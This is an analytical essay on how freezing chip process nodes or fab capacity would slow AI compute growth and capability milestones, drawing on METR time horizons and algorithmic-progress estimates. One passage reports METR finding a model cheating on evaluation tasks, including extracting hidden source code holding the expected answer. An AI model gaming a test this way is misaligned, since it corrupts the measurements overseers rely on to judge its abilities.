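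These figures are not directly comparable with Epoch AI's 11% for 2024 and 2025. Epoch counts only AI chips from four designers and divides by all leading-edge wafers. SemiAnalysis also counts the general processors and networking chips that AI data centres need, and divides by 3-nanometre wafers only.

TSMC's sales give a rough idea of AI's share across the newest nodes. In the third quarter of 2026, the 3-nanometre process brought in 33% of its wafer revenue, the 5-nanometre process 28% and the 2-nanometre process 8%, according to *台積電法說四大焦點 穩定軍心* (周, 2026). If AI accounts for 60% of the 3-nanometre revenue, that alone is 29% of the revenue from all three. Nvidia still makes large numbers of Blackwell chips on a version of the 5-nanometre process, so AI's share of that revenue is probably between a third and a half.

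A cap on new fabs has little effect on AI companies as long as they can outbid phone makers for wafers. They can afford to pay a lot because logic makes up only about 14% of an AI chip's component cost, according to Epoch AI, so doubling the price of a logic wafer would raise that cost by about 14%.

How long AI can go on taking other buyers' wafers depends on its current share and on how fast its demand grows:

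years left = ln(1 ÷ AI's share) ÷ ln(yearly growth in AI's demand for wafers)

At Dean's growth rate of 1.65x a year, AI would go from using 11% of a fixed capacity to using all of it in 4.4 years. Starting from a third would take 2.2 years, from a half 1.4 years, and from 60% only one year. If capacity stopped growing in late 2026, AI would therefore run out of 3-nanometre wafers to take from other buyers during 2027. If AI chip designers could use every leading-edge process equally well, they would run out in 2028 or early 2029. In practice AI would reach the limit a little sooner, because some of the other buyers need their chips badly enough to match AI's prices.

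Chiam and colleagues calculate that a quarter of the 3-nanometre wafers meant for smartphones in 2026 would make about 700,000 more Rubin chips. All of those wafers would make 2.8 million. Dean projects that one Rubin equals six H100s, so this would add about 17 million H100-equivalents, compared with the roughly 25 million that AI companies are on course to add this year. Using every smartphone wafer for AI chips would therefore increase output by about two-thirds, which is one year of growth at Dean's rate.

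### Packaging, memory and power

Extra wafers can't become finished AI chips without enough memory and packaging. Epoch AI found that packaging was the main bottleneck in late 2024 and early 2025, and that memory replaced it during 2025. Chiam and colleagues thought the packaging shortage was easing by March 2026, partly because TSMC can outsource some of the work. TSMC also had little reason to build more packaging lines than its supply of 3-nanometre wafers could fill.

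Production of high-bandwidth memory is harder to expand. All three suppliers have effectively sold out, and large customers have offered to pay for new production lines at one of them, SK Hynix. AI companies can take capacity from ordinary memory, just as they take logic wafers from phones, but each bit of high-bandwidth memory uses about three times as much wafer as a bit of ordinary memory. Chiam and colleagues estimate that a 25% fall in sales of consumer devices would free ordinary memory equal, in bits, to nearly 80% of this year's demand for high-bandwidth memory. Converted to high-bandwidth memory, that capacity would meet only about a quarter of the demand.

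A freeze on nodes would make power a tighter limit on AI compute, while a freeze on fabs would not affect that limit. In Dean's model, the power needed for each H100-equivalent falls from 1.3 kilowatts in 2023 to 0.7 in 2026. At 0.7 kilowatts each, 40 million of them would draw 28 gigawatts. Epoch AI estimates that a one-gigawatt data centre takes about two years to build, so AI companies could respond to less efficient chips by building more power supply, but not quickly.

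### Frozen fab capacity

A freeze on new fabs would interrupt a very large expansion. TSMC has nearly 20 fabs under construction and expects its 2-nanometre capacity to double in 2027. It plans to spend $60–64 billion on equipment and buildings in 2026, and Focus Taiwan's *TSMC raises 2026 sales growth forecast to 44%, leaves capex unchanged* (2026) reports that the company expects spending to keep rising. TSMC is also converting 5-nanometre equipment to make 3-nanometre chips. A cap on total wafers would allow this conversion, so AI chipmakers could get some of the additional wafers they most want without new fabs.

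Suppose total capacity for leading-edge wafers stops growing today, and the fabs now under construction add none. AI starts with a third of the wafers and can eventually get 90%, or 2.7 times as many. AI's demand for wafers grows 1.65x a year, and the compute from each wafer grows 1.35x a year. Without the freeze, capacity would grow either 15% a year, Dean's estimate of recent expansion, or 25% a year, roughly how fast he expects AI chip production to grow once wafers limit it.

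| AI compute produced per year, relative to today | After 5 years | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| Fab capacity frozen | 12x | 54x |
| Capacity grows 15% a year | 24x | 220x |
| Capacity grows 25% a year | 37x | 510x |

For the first two years, the freeze doesn't affect production of AI compute, because AI chips can still be made on wafers taken from other products. After that, production grows only as fast as AI chips improve. The freeze cuts production to between a third and a half of what it would have been by the fifth year, and to between a tenth and a quarter by the tenth.

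These gaps are about as large as those from freezing the node, but more spending would not close them. Under a node freeze, a developer with more money can buy more of the same chips. Once AI has nearly all the wafers, more money mostly raises their price and the profits of the companies that make and sell the chips.

The two freezes would also reinforce each other. If process nodes stopped advancing too, AI production would reach only 5 to 8 times today's level after five years and 10 to 22 times after ten.

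The calculation leaves out memory, and a freeze that also covered memory fabs would affect AI sooner. A freeze only on starting new fabs would take longer to affect AI than the table suggests, because fabs already under construction would still open.

### When spending can no longer multiply

Better chips have supplied only a quarter of the growth in training compute because spending has grown so fast. Spending cannot keep growing at this rate. If the cost of a training run starts at $1 billion today and rises 3.5-fold a year, it will reach $525 billion in five years and $276 trillion in ten, which is more than the world produces in a year. As spending growth slows, compute will grow more slowly and better chips will account for a larger share of that growth, even if chips improve no faster than before.

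| Yearly growth in spending | Yearly growth in compute | Share from better chips |
|---|---|---|
| 3.5x | 5.2x | 24% |
| 2x | 3.0x | 37% |
| 1.5x | 2.2x | 50% |
| 1.2x | 1.8x | 69% |
| None | 1.49x | 100% |

AI already appears to be moving down this table. According to Epoch AI's quarterly sales data, spending on AI chips rose from $15.5 billion in the last quarter of 2023 to $38.5 billion a year later and $60.1 billion in the last quarter of 2025. Spending grew 2.5-fold in the first of those years and 1.6-fold in the second. Over the same two years, the share of growth in computing power that came from better price-performance rose from 29% to 57%.

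A single year is weak evidence of a trend, and 2025 was unusual because Nvidia's customers were switching to its Blackwell chips. The figure for the whole period since the start of 2023 is about 25% in the same data. Buyers may also find more money, since AI revenue is still growing, but they have less room to increase spending than before. Capital spending at Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle together was on course to exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, so further increases will depend more on borrowing and outside investors.

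A freeze on chip progress would therefore slow AI more now than it would have in 2023, and it could slow AI even more by 2030. In 2023, developers could have made up for worse chips by spending more and taking wafers from other industries, but both are getting harder.

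## How much delay a given slowdown in compute would bring

Freezing the process node would remove perhaps a tenth of the growth in training compute. Converting that into months of delay requires a measure of AI capability and a rule linking that measure to compute. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, derive such a rule for a measure called the time horizon.

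### What a time horizon measures

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, introduced the time horizon in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025). The researchers timed human experts on software tasks and had AI systems attempt the same ones. A system's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, at which it succeeds half the time. A system with a two-hour horizon completes about half of the tasks that take an expert two hours, even if it needs only minutes itself. Its 80% horizon is shorter because systems are more reliable on shorter tasks.

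Kwa and colleagues found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and perhaps faster since 2024. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) lists METR's results: 4 minutes for GPT-4 in 2023, 3 hours for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. After revising its tasks in January, METR (2026) estimated a doubling time of 196.5 days for the whole period but 130.8 days since 2023.

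METR published its newest results in November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of tasks AI can finish now doubles about every 3.6 months.

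### From compute to time horizon

Whitfill and colleagues start with two equations:

Y = F(A × C)

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

In the first, Y is the time horizon, C is training compute and A is algorithmic efficiency, so A × C is effective compute. F can be any smooth function. The other equation describes how fast algorithms improve. E is the compute that researchers spend on experiments, λ sets how much extra experiments help, and β sets how much harder each improvement is to find than the one before. The argument then goes:

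1. Effective compute is a product, so its growth rate is the growth rate of C plus that of A. The horizon grows γ times as fast, where γ is the percentage by which the horizon rises when training compute rises by 1% and algorithms stay the same.
2. Dividing the equation for algorithms by A shows that A's growth rate is proportional to E^λ ÷ A^β. If algorithms improve too fast for the growth in experiments, the bottom of this fraction outgrows the top and progress slows. If they improve too slowly, it speeds up. It settles where A grows λ/β times as fast as E.
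3. If developers split their research compute between training and experiments in fixed proportions, C and E both grow at the same rate as the total. The horizon's growth rate is then γ × (1 + λ/β) × the growth rate of research compute.
4. From 2019 to 2025 the horizon and compute both grew at steady rates, so γ must have been constant too. If it stays constant, halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of the horizon.

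Growth rates here are logarithmic, as are the shares of compute growth that come from chips and spending. If compute has been growing fivefold a year, halving its growth rate means it grows 2.2-fold a year.

Whitfill and colleagues estimate γ at about 0.454 and use an earlier estimate of 0.95 for λ/β. Ten times as much training compute would therefore make the horizon 2.8 times as long if algorithms stayed the same, and 7.7 times as long if compute for experiments also grew tenfold. So about half the effect of compute comes from larger training runs, and half from the better algorithms that researchers find by running more experiments.

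The weak point is the equation for algorithms, in which progress depends on experiments but not on the number of researchers. Under this equation, a company that hired a million AI researchers without getting more chips would improve its algorithms no faster. This rules out a software-only singularity, in which AI systems improve their own methods faster and faster on the same hardware. Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption is open to dispute, and Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* examines models in which extra researchers help, up to a limit set by compute.

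Including human researchers in the model changes the estimate only slightly. When Whitfill and colleagues give researchers about two-thirds of the weight in algorithmic progress and let OpenAI's staff keep growing 1.6-fold a year, halving the growth of compute cuts the growth of the horizon by 45% instead of 50%. In the extreme case where algorithms improve at the same pace regardless of compute, the slowdown would matter only through smaller training runs, and the cut would be about 26%.

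### The test on Llama and Qwen

If γ is constant and the algorithms stay the same, horizon plotted against training compute on logarithmic axes should be a straight line. Whitfill and colleagues tested this on two families of language models, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. Each developer trained its family in several sizes, using nearly the same methods but very different amounts of compute.

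Whitfill and colleagues fitted a single slope to 30 data points and let each combination of model family and benchmark have its own starting level. The fit gave an R² of 0.906, where 1 would mean that every point lay exactly on its line. The trend flattened slightly at the top, possibly because Meta trained all sizes of Llama on the same text, so some sizes used their compute less efficiently than others. They therefore replaced each model's compute with the smallest amount that could have trained an equally good model, which raised the R² to 0.949.

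The fit is weaker evidence than it appears. The 30 points come from only two model families, and the same models appear several times because they were tested on several benchmarks. Most of the horizons are estimated from benchmark scores, and METR measured Llama's directly but less carefully than usual. The test also covers only the effect of training compute. The other half of the predicted effect depends on whether experiments drive algorithmic progress, which the test doesn't address.

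The slope is uncertain too. Whitfill and colleagues use it to estimate that algorithms have been improving by 3.5x a year, which agrees with other research, but their 95% confidence interval runs from about 2x to 37x.

### The forecast

To forecast the horizon, Whitfill and colleagues scale its past growth by the change in the growth of compute:

future horizon growth = past horizon growth × (future compute growth ÷ past compute growth)

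The forecast uses OpenAI's plans for spending on compute up to 2030, as The Information reported them in September 2025, and assumes that growth then continues at the 2029–2030 rate. Under these assumptions, compute follows its past trend until about 2028 and then grows more slowly. The forecast also assumes that chips keep improving as before, so the delay comes entirely from slower growth in spending. Slower chip progress would add to that delay.

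On this path, AI reaches a one-month horizon at 50% reliability in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% reliability, it reaches that horizon seven years later than it would if the trend continued. The delay is longer because the 80% horizon is further behind, so more of its growth has to happen after compute slows.

Whitfill and colleagues also tried a version in which γ falls as compute grows, which the flattening in the Llama and Qwen data might suggest. Each further gain then needs more compute than the last, and the delay in reaching a one-week horizon at 50% reliability rises from two years to seven.

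These dates have proved too late. If the horizon had doubled every seven months after GPT-5, it would have reached 40 hours in about October 2027. GPT-6 Astra reached that level about a year sooner, according to the figures Faisal reports. The version with falling returns, which put a one-week horizon in the 2030s, was furthest off. This shows that seven months per doubling is the wrong starting point, but not what would happen if compute slowed down, because the forecast slowdown has not started.

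The compute inputs have also changed. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing power grew 4.5-fold in 2025, while spending on AI chips across the industry grew only 1.6-fold. If OpenAI can keep spending more than it planned in 2025, the slowdown will start later and the forecast delays will shrink. If money runs short before 2028, the delays will grow.

The recent acceleration is harder to fit into the model, because step 4 relies on steady growth in the horizon. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post, offers an explanation that would preserve the link between compute and horizon growth. Developers have been spending a rapidly growing share of their compute on reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding successful attempts at tasks. That share cannot rise forever, so the post predicts that horizon growth will slow from about 10x a year, starting in 2026 or 2027. A doubling time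 of 3.6 months is still 10x a year, so growth had not begun to slow by November 2026.

### Converting a slowdown into months

Suppose AI has a 50% horizon of 16 hours and the milestone is a work-month of 167 hours:

doublings needed = log₂(167 ÷ 16) = 3.4

months needed = doublings × months per doubling ÷ share of compute growth that remains

At four months per doubling, AI would reach the milestone in 13.5 months. If the growth rate of compute fell by a fifth, it would take about 17 months, a delay of about 3.5 months. If the growth rate fell by half, it would take 27 months, a delay of 13.5 months.

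At the old rate of seven months per doubling, AI would have needed about 24 months, and halving compute growth would have added another 24. A given percentage cut in compute growth causes less delay when AI is improving faster.

The delay is shorter still with November's figures, because AI starts with a horizon of about 40 hours, which doubles every 3.6 months. The column for a node freeze uses the estimate that newer nodes supply 7% to 14% of the growth in training compute.

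| Milestone | Time with no restraint | Delay from a node freeze | Delay if compute growth falls by a fifth | Delay if it falls by half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One month of work (167 hours) | 7 months | 0.6–1.2 months | 2 months | 7 months |
| One year of work (2,000 hours) | 20 months | 1.5–3.3 months | 5 months | 20 months |
| Ten years of work (20,000 hours) | 32 months | 2.4–5.3 months | 8 months | 32 months |

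A node freeze would delay advanced AI by two weeks to about five months, depending on the milestone. These delays are short even under the model's assumption that algorithms depend entirely on compute.

A node freeze would cause a longer delay if growth in spending slowed first. If spending on training only doubled each year instead of growing 3.5-fold, compute would grow threefold a year instead of fivefold, and by the same rule each doubling of the horizon would take 5.4 months. AI would then reach the one-year milestone after 31 months, and a node freeze would add another 4 to 8 months.

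Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* gives a physical reason to expect compute growth to slow without any policy. Larger data centres take longer to build, and Meta's Hyperion, at over 1.5 gigawatts, has a lead time of four to five years. When growth is slower, the same percentage cut in compute growth causes a longer delay. But if developers are waiting for buildings and power, having fewer chips may not slow them at all.

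### How far to trust the horizon figures

The example starts at 16 hours because METR warns in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that longer measurements are unreliable with its January tasks. The best systems could do all but a few of those tasks, so METR had little evidence of where their abilities ended. Lee points out that even the 12-hour estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 has a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours. At four months per doubling, halving the growth of compute would delay a one-month horizon by 20 months if the true figure were 5 hours, but by only 5 months if it were 66 hours.

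Cheating also makes time horizons harder to measure. In June, METR (2026) detected cheating more often in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested in the same setup. In one task, the system extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. The measured time horizon depended heavily on how METR counted such attempts.

METR's November update adds much longer tasks, though their lengths are estimates. It also adds work that a computer cannot check, and AI does worse on it. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked AI systems to design new evaluations and its staff judged none of them useful. If dangerous AI needs the kind of judgment required to design a useful evaluation, it may be further away than METR's time horizon suggests. A restraint on chips would then have more time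 to take effect, but a chart of software tasks would not show how long the delay would be.

### Why a late restraint buys little

Under the rule, each remaining doubling adds the same delay. If a government halves the growth of compute when AI is five doublings from a dangerous level, it delays that level by five of the original doubling times. If it waits until AI is one doubling away, the delay is one doubling time, which is under four months at the current pace.

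The last few doublings would slow down even less than that. The rule describes the pace at which progress eventually settles, and progress would take time to reach that pace after a cut in compute growth. Algorithms would at first keep improving almost as fast, because researchers would still have nearly all the compute they had expected to have for experiments. Whitfill and colleagues estimate that half of the adjustment takes a matter of months. They also note that companies need time to turn new compute into finished systems, so some of what AI can do next year depends on hardware that developers already own.

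A general restriction on chips takes even longer to work. If fab capacity stopped growing today, AI companies could take wafers from other products for about two years before their own supply suffered. At the current pace, AI would reach the one-year milestone in 20 months, before the freeze had any effect. The freeze could slow AI only in the last eight months before the ten-year milestone. A government that wants to delay AI with a general chip policy therefore has to act years before the danger is close, when evidence of that danger is weakest.

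### Another model of the delay

*AI Futures Model* (2025), from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, also starts from METR's trend but doesn't assume that compute alone drives research. It forecasts when AI will be able to replace a company's entire coding staff, a milestone it calls the automated coder. The forecasters guess what time horizon this would take and then adjust the trend in three ways. They account for slower growth in compute and staff as companies run into limits on chips, money, energy and hiring. They also account for faster progress as AI takes over some of the research. Finally, they allow that later doublings of the horizon may be easier than earlier ones, since a system that could outperform people at tasks of every length would have an infinite horizon.

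The model gives some idea of the delay that slower compute growth would cause over several years. The group's previous model put a similar milestone, the superhuman coder, in January 2027, and the new one puts it in December 2031. About one year of the difference comes from assuming slower growth in the leading developer's compute and staff, and another from counting compute for experiments as an input to research at all.

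Stopping compute growth completely causes a much longer delay if it happens early. Under one set of the project's assumptions, AI reaches the automated coder milestone in 2030. If compute for training and experiments stops growing at the start of 2027, that date moves to 2039, a delay of about nine years. If growth stops at the start of 2029, the date moves only to March 2031, a delay of about one year, because developers would already have much more compute and would have made most of the progress needed.

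A general restraint on chips would leave compute growing, so the nine years are not a forecast of the delay it would bring. Even if both nodes and fab capacity were frozen, yearly production of AI compute could still rise at least fivefold in five years. AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* describes how the United States and China could postpone superintelligence from 2030 to 2040, but that scenario is a recommendation that depends on decisive action by both governments, not a forecast for a general restraint on chips.

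The shape of the horizon trend matters about as much as many of the policies. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the model's forecasters, found that assuming steady doublings, rather than doublings that each come more easily than the last, moved the forecast arrival of the automated coder five years later, to 2034. Assuming steady doublings every four months brought it back to 2030. An estimated two-year delay from a policy is therefore smaller than the disagreement about when AI would arrive without it.

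### Progress without faster growth in compute

New evidence from Anthropic makes it harder to believe that AI progress is strictly proportional to compute. METR spent 11 weeks studying the company's internal research and reported the results in November 2026. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that benchmark scores for Anthropic's systems have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause.

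Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* reports METR's best guess that about 80% of the speed-up comes from Anthropic using its own AI for research. Anthropic removed most of the reasoning behind that number from the public version, so outsiders cannot check it. The estimated range for the speed-up itself is also wide, from 1.3 to 3 times. But even a 1.3-times speed-up is hard to explain if progress can accelerate only when compute does.

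Suppose growth in compute used to drive all progress, and AI systems doing research have since raised the rate of progress from 1 to 1.9. Suppose also that the extra 0.9 would continue whatever happened to chips. Halving the growth of compute would then reduce the rate from 1.9 to 1.4, a cut of 26% instead of 50%, and the delay to a one-year horizon would shrink from 20 months to about 7. The true delay would probably be longer, because both the AI systems and the experiments they design need chips.

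## Whether better algorithms would make up for slower chips

METR's findings at Anthropic suggest that AI research can speed up without faster growth in compute. This strengthens an old objection to slowing chip progress, that AI would still improve because researchers would keep getting more out of the hardware they already have.

How much this weakens the policy depends on whether algorithms need better chips to keep improving. Suppose they don't, and that compute grows fivefold a year and algorithmic efficiency threefold, so that effective compute grows 15-fold. A node freeze that removes 7% to 14% of the growth in compute would lower this to between 12-fold and 13.4-fold. AI would progress 4% to 8% more slowly and reach a one-year time horizon 0.9 to 1.8 months late. The delay would be 1.5 to 3.3 months if algorithms slowed down along with chips, as Whitfill and colleagues assume. Algorithmic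 progress that doesn't depend on better chips would therefore shorten the delay, but it would cancel the delay only if the scarcity of chips made algorithms improve faster.

### How fast algorithms improve

*Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) gives the best-known estimate. Using language models from 2012 to 2023, it found that the compute needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months, or fell nearly threefold a year. In 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, guessed that the fall was about fourfold a year, according to *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026).

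Newer estimates are higher. Anson Ho collects several in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026) and adds his own best guess. The highest are in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants governments to restrict AI hardware.

| Estimate | What it covers | Gain per year | Range |
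|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Pre-training | 3x | 1.5x to 64x |
| Epoch AI, December 2025 | Mostly pre-training | 6x | 2x to 50x |
| Ho's best guess, February 2026 | All training | 10x | 2x to 50x |
| MIRI's measurements, December 2025 | Matching earlier systems | 16x or 57x | – |
| MIRI's overall guess | Matching earlier systems | 20x | 2x to 200x |

Some of the disagreement is about what to count. The threefold estimate leaves out gains from post-training, which refines a model after pre-training, the stage in which it learns from a huge body of text. Developers have gained a lot from post-training since 2023.

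MIRI separately measures how fast the compute needed to match an existing system falls. For each of a series of scores on an index of ten benchmarks, it tracked the least compute any model had used so far to reach that score, and calculated how quickly this minimum fell. The median rate across the scores was 16x a year, and a weighted average was 57x.

Catching up can take much less compute than going first. A follower knows the goal is possible and can use the leader's system to generate training data, a technique called distillation. In an early example, a small model named DistilBERT kept 97% of the abilities of the larger model it learned from, using 3% of the compute. But as Epoch AI points out, distillation does not help a developer get past the best existing system, because somebody has to train the larger model first.

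Nobody can measure progress at the frontier so directly, because that would require knowing how well researchers in, say, 2015 could have done with today's compute and their own methods. Progress there might even be faster than the rate researchers can measure. In *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020), Hernandez and Brown found that the compute needed for one image-recognition result fell 44-fold from 2012 to 2019, or about 1.7-fold a year. They noted that before anyone achieves a result, existing methods might need an astronomical amount of compute to produce it. If so, the improvements that first make the result possible are larger than any that researchers can measure afterwards.

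The frontier rate matters for a policy meant to postpone the first dangerous system, while the catch-up rate determines how soon others can copy that system with fewer chips.

All of these estimates rest on little data. MIRI's results range from 2x a year at one score to 30,000x at another. Grok 3, which xAI trained with a great deal of compute, was the first model to reach the second score, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet matched it with far less compute about a week later. Algorithms did not improve that much in a week. Without Grok 3 and one other suspect model, the weighted average falls to 44x, though the median stays at 16x. Epoch's estimate of 6x depends heavily on 12 models, all from Meta's Llama series.

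More data would not remove selection bias from estimates of algorithmic progress. Whitfill's *Selection bias in observational estimates of algorithmic progress* shows that estimates come out too low if the developers with the best algorithms also use the most compute, and too high if they use the least. The error could be as large as ninefold.

Still, the critics disagree less than the ranges suggest. In the comments on *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, a reader who thought the method unreliable expected the compute needed to match a leading Chinese model to fall about 13-fold in the following year, while MIRI expected 20-fold. Catch-up progress is probably well above threefold a year.

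### Gains that appear only at large scale

Rapid algorithmic progress would make chip restraint less effective only if that progress continued on the same hardware. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, give a reason to doubt that it would. They tried to account for an estimated 22,000-fold gain in the efficiency of language models between 2012 and 2023.

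Researchers started with a small transformer, the design behind today's language models, and changed one modern component at a time to measure how much more compute the model needed to perform equally well. Most changes raised the compute needed by less than 2x. Multiplying the separate gains, including the gain from switching from LSTMs (the leading earlier design) to transformers, gives 21.7x, but the combined gain was only 7.9x because the benefits overlap.

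The researchers then trained transformers and LSTMs of various sizes. The transformer's advantage grew with scale. It needed 7.9 times less compute than an LSTM to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times less to reach a higher one. The breakdown below extends these trends to 2023 levels of compute, with shares on the same logarithmic scale as before.

| Source of gain by 2023 | Gain | Share of gain |
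|---|---|---|
| Switching from LSTMs to early transformers | 352x | 72% |
| Better balance between model size and amount of training text | 3.7x | 16% |
| All other changes | 2.6x | 12% |

Only the gain in the last row stays about the same at every scale. The total is roughly 3,360x, which leaves another 6.5x to explain, perhaps by better data. For a tiny training run of 10¹⁶ FLOP, the gain over about ten years might be only 20x, less than the 32x that Moore's law would provide in that time.

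Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, use two equations to show why this matters when compute stops growing:

Independent gains: capability = algorithms × compute

Scale-dependent gains: capability = (the smaller of algorithms and compute) × compute

If algorithms and compute are both at 100, capability is 10,000 under either equation. If algorithms then improve tenfold on the same chips, capability rises to 100,000 with independent gains but stays at 10,000 with scale-dependent gains until developers get more compute.

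Real progress lies somewhere between these extremes. The transformer was a genuine discovery that helped even at small scale, but developers already have it, so on a fixed stock of chips they could not benefit from it again. Gundlach and colleagues give the example of a newer kind of transformer that activates only part of itself for each piece of text. As compute grows, its advantage over an LSTM rises by about 63% a year, while its advantage over an ordinary transformer stays at about 2x. The measured rate of algorithmic progress for the same series of models can therefore be rapid or zero, depending on the baseline.

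These experiments seem to be less conclusive evidence against fully independent gains than Cunningham and colleagues think. The largest models had 29 million parameters (the adjustable numbers a model learns), and the LSTM results come from runs below 10¹⁷ FLOP. Applying them to 2023 means extending a trend across five orders of magnitude. The breakdown is also sensitive to how well LSTMs scale, and few people have tried to scale them well.

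The experiments do not test data or post-training either, and these may account for much of the recent progress. Epoch AI notes that AI improved in the year to February 2026 without much growth in training compute. Better data can explain that more easily than scale-dependent algorithms can. Developers now filter their text carefully, create synthetic examples and spend billions of dollars on data, including simulated tasks for AI to practise on. Some of these improvements may also work better at scale, but nobody has established how much they depend on it. A chip restraint would probably slow progress in model design more than progress in training data.

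### What it takes to find an improvement

Even if better algorithms pay off mainly at large scale, researchers might discover them on small computers. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) catalogues 36 innovations used to pre-train two leading models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and estimates how much compute each innovation's developers used and how powerful their hardware was.

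He then asked which innovations could still have happened under a strict limit on compute. Half could have, even if nobody had been allowed more total compute than it took to train GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, or more than eight H100s. He concludes that limits on compute alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically. A node freeze is a far weaker limit than either of the two he considered.

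But half of the innovations do not necessarily account for half of the progress. In Gundlach's breakdown, two changes account for nearly all of the gain, so a limit that blocked only those two would have mattered more than one that blocked dozens of others. Barnett also found that among innovations needing significant resources, the amount required doubled every year, so a limit that was harmless in 2019 may not be harmless now.

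Failed experiments are also easy to undercount. A commenter on *Algorithmic Improvement Is Probably Faster Than Scaling Now* argues that most of the clever ideas would never have appeared if computing hadn't become cheaper, because researchers found them by trial and error and only afterwards gave a neater account of how they did it. Ideas that work on a small model also often fail on a large one, so a developer has to test them at scale before relying on them.

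The way developers use their chips supports this view. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that about 10% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went into final training runs, and the rest into experiments and other training that did not directly produce a released model. A developer facing a shortage could therefore move chips from experiments to its next big run and train a larger model than its total supply would suggest, but it would then have fewer new methods for the run after that.

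### Chinese developers with fewer chips

Scarcity might also change what researchers look for. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that developers may have found algorithms that suit large scale because growing compute gave them good reason to look for them. If developers expected a long shortage, they might look for methods that get more out of small training runs, as university labs already do. Today's scale-dependent gains would then be weak evidence of what people could achieve under a freeze.

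China offers the nearest thing to a test, because US export controls have limited the chips that its companies can buy and the tools for making them. Its developers have certainly become efficient. Epoch estimates that DeepSeek used 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train V3.2-Exp, which came out in September 2025. That is about a sixth of the compute that OpenAI's reported hardware implies for GPT-4, yet DeepSeek's model scored 65.9 on the index that MIRI used, compared with 21.5 for GPT-4. Alibaba improved just as quickly. Its Qwen3-30B-A3B outperformed a model that the company had released seven and a half months earlier, with about a tenth of the training compute. (Newer models often reason at length before answering, so they save on training partly by using more compute later.)

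This does not show that the shortage caused the efficiency. OpenAI faces no export controls, yet its gpt-oss-20b did much better than GPT-3 on a broad knowledge test with the same amount of training compute, which works out to a gain of 2x to 5x a year. Efficiency is also valuable to developers with plenty of chips, because they can use the compute they save to train larger models.

Chinese companies have also been following companies that did have the chips. DeepSeek came close to o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, within months and with less training compute. Epoch AI finds this unsurprising if software becomes several times more efficient each year, especially if DeepSeek trained its model on the outputs of other companies' models, a practice called distillation. Distillation does not explain all of China's progress, however. A worldwide restraint on chips would slow the leaders too,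 so there would be fewer advanced systems to copy.

Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that final training runs take up only a small share of research compute in China, as they do elsewhere. This suggests that scarcity has not made experiments unnecessary for Chinese companies. The Chinese record shows that a developer can stay fairly close to the frontier with fewer chips, but it is weak evidence that the frontier would keep moving at the same speed if everyone had fewer chips.

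### AI that improves AI on the same chips

The objection becomes most serious if AI takes over the research, because it could then improve itself in a feedback loop without new hardware, which the model by Whitfill and colleagues rules out. Cunningham and colleagues call this self-sustaining acceleration if progress keeps speeding up while compute, human labour and other outside inputs stay fixed. It happens when:

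return to research × effect of capability on research × effect of algorithms on capability > 1

The return to research is how fast algorithms improve relative to how fast the research inputs grow. Both rates have been about threefold a year, so the return is about 1. The other two terms use the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's scores on many benchmarks. Making algorithms ten times more efficient adds about 15 points to the index, so the last term is 6.5.

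The product therefore exceeds 1 only if each extra point on the index raises research productivity by more than 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet this condition if switching from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 raised its research productivity by that much.

In a survey, researchers at Anthropic reported that AI made them about four times as productive. Spread over the 16 points Claude gained after February 2025, that is 9% per point, well below 15%. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. A METR survey of technical workers found gains of only 1.4x to 2x, which would be 2% to 4% per point. At such values, AI would keep improving on a fixed stock of chips, but more and more slowly.

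The threshold is uncertain. Eth and Davidson of Forethought, a research group that studies such feedback loops, point out that estimates of the return are based on algorithms improving only threefold a year. If they improve tenfold, as Ho guesses, with the same growth in inputs, the return rises to 2.1 and the threshold drops to about 7%, so Anthropic's self-reported 9% would be enough. But if some of that tenfold gain came from larger training runs, research effort accounts for less of it and the threshold goes back up.

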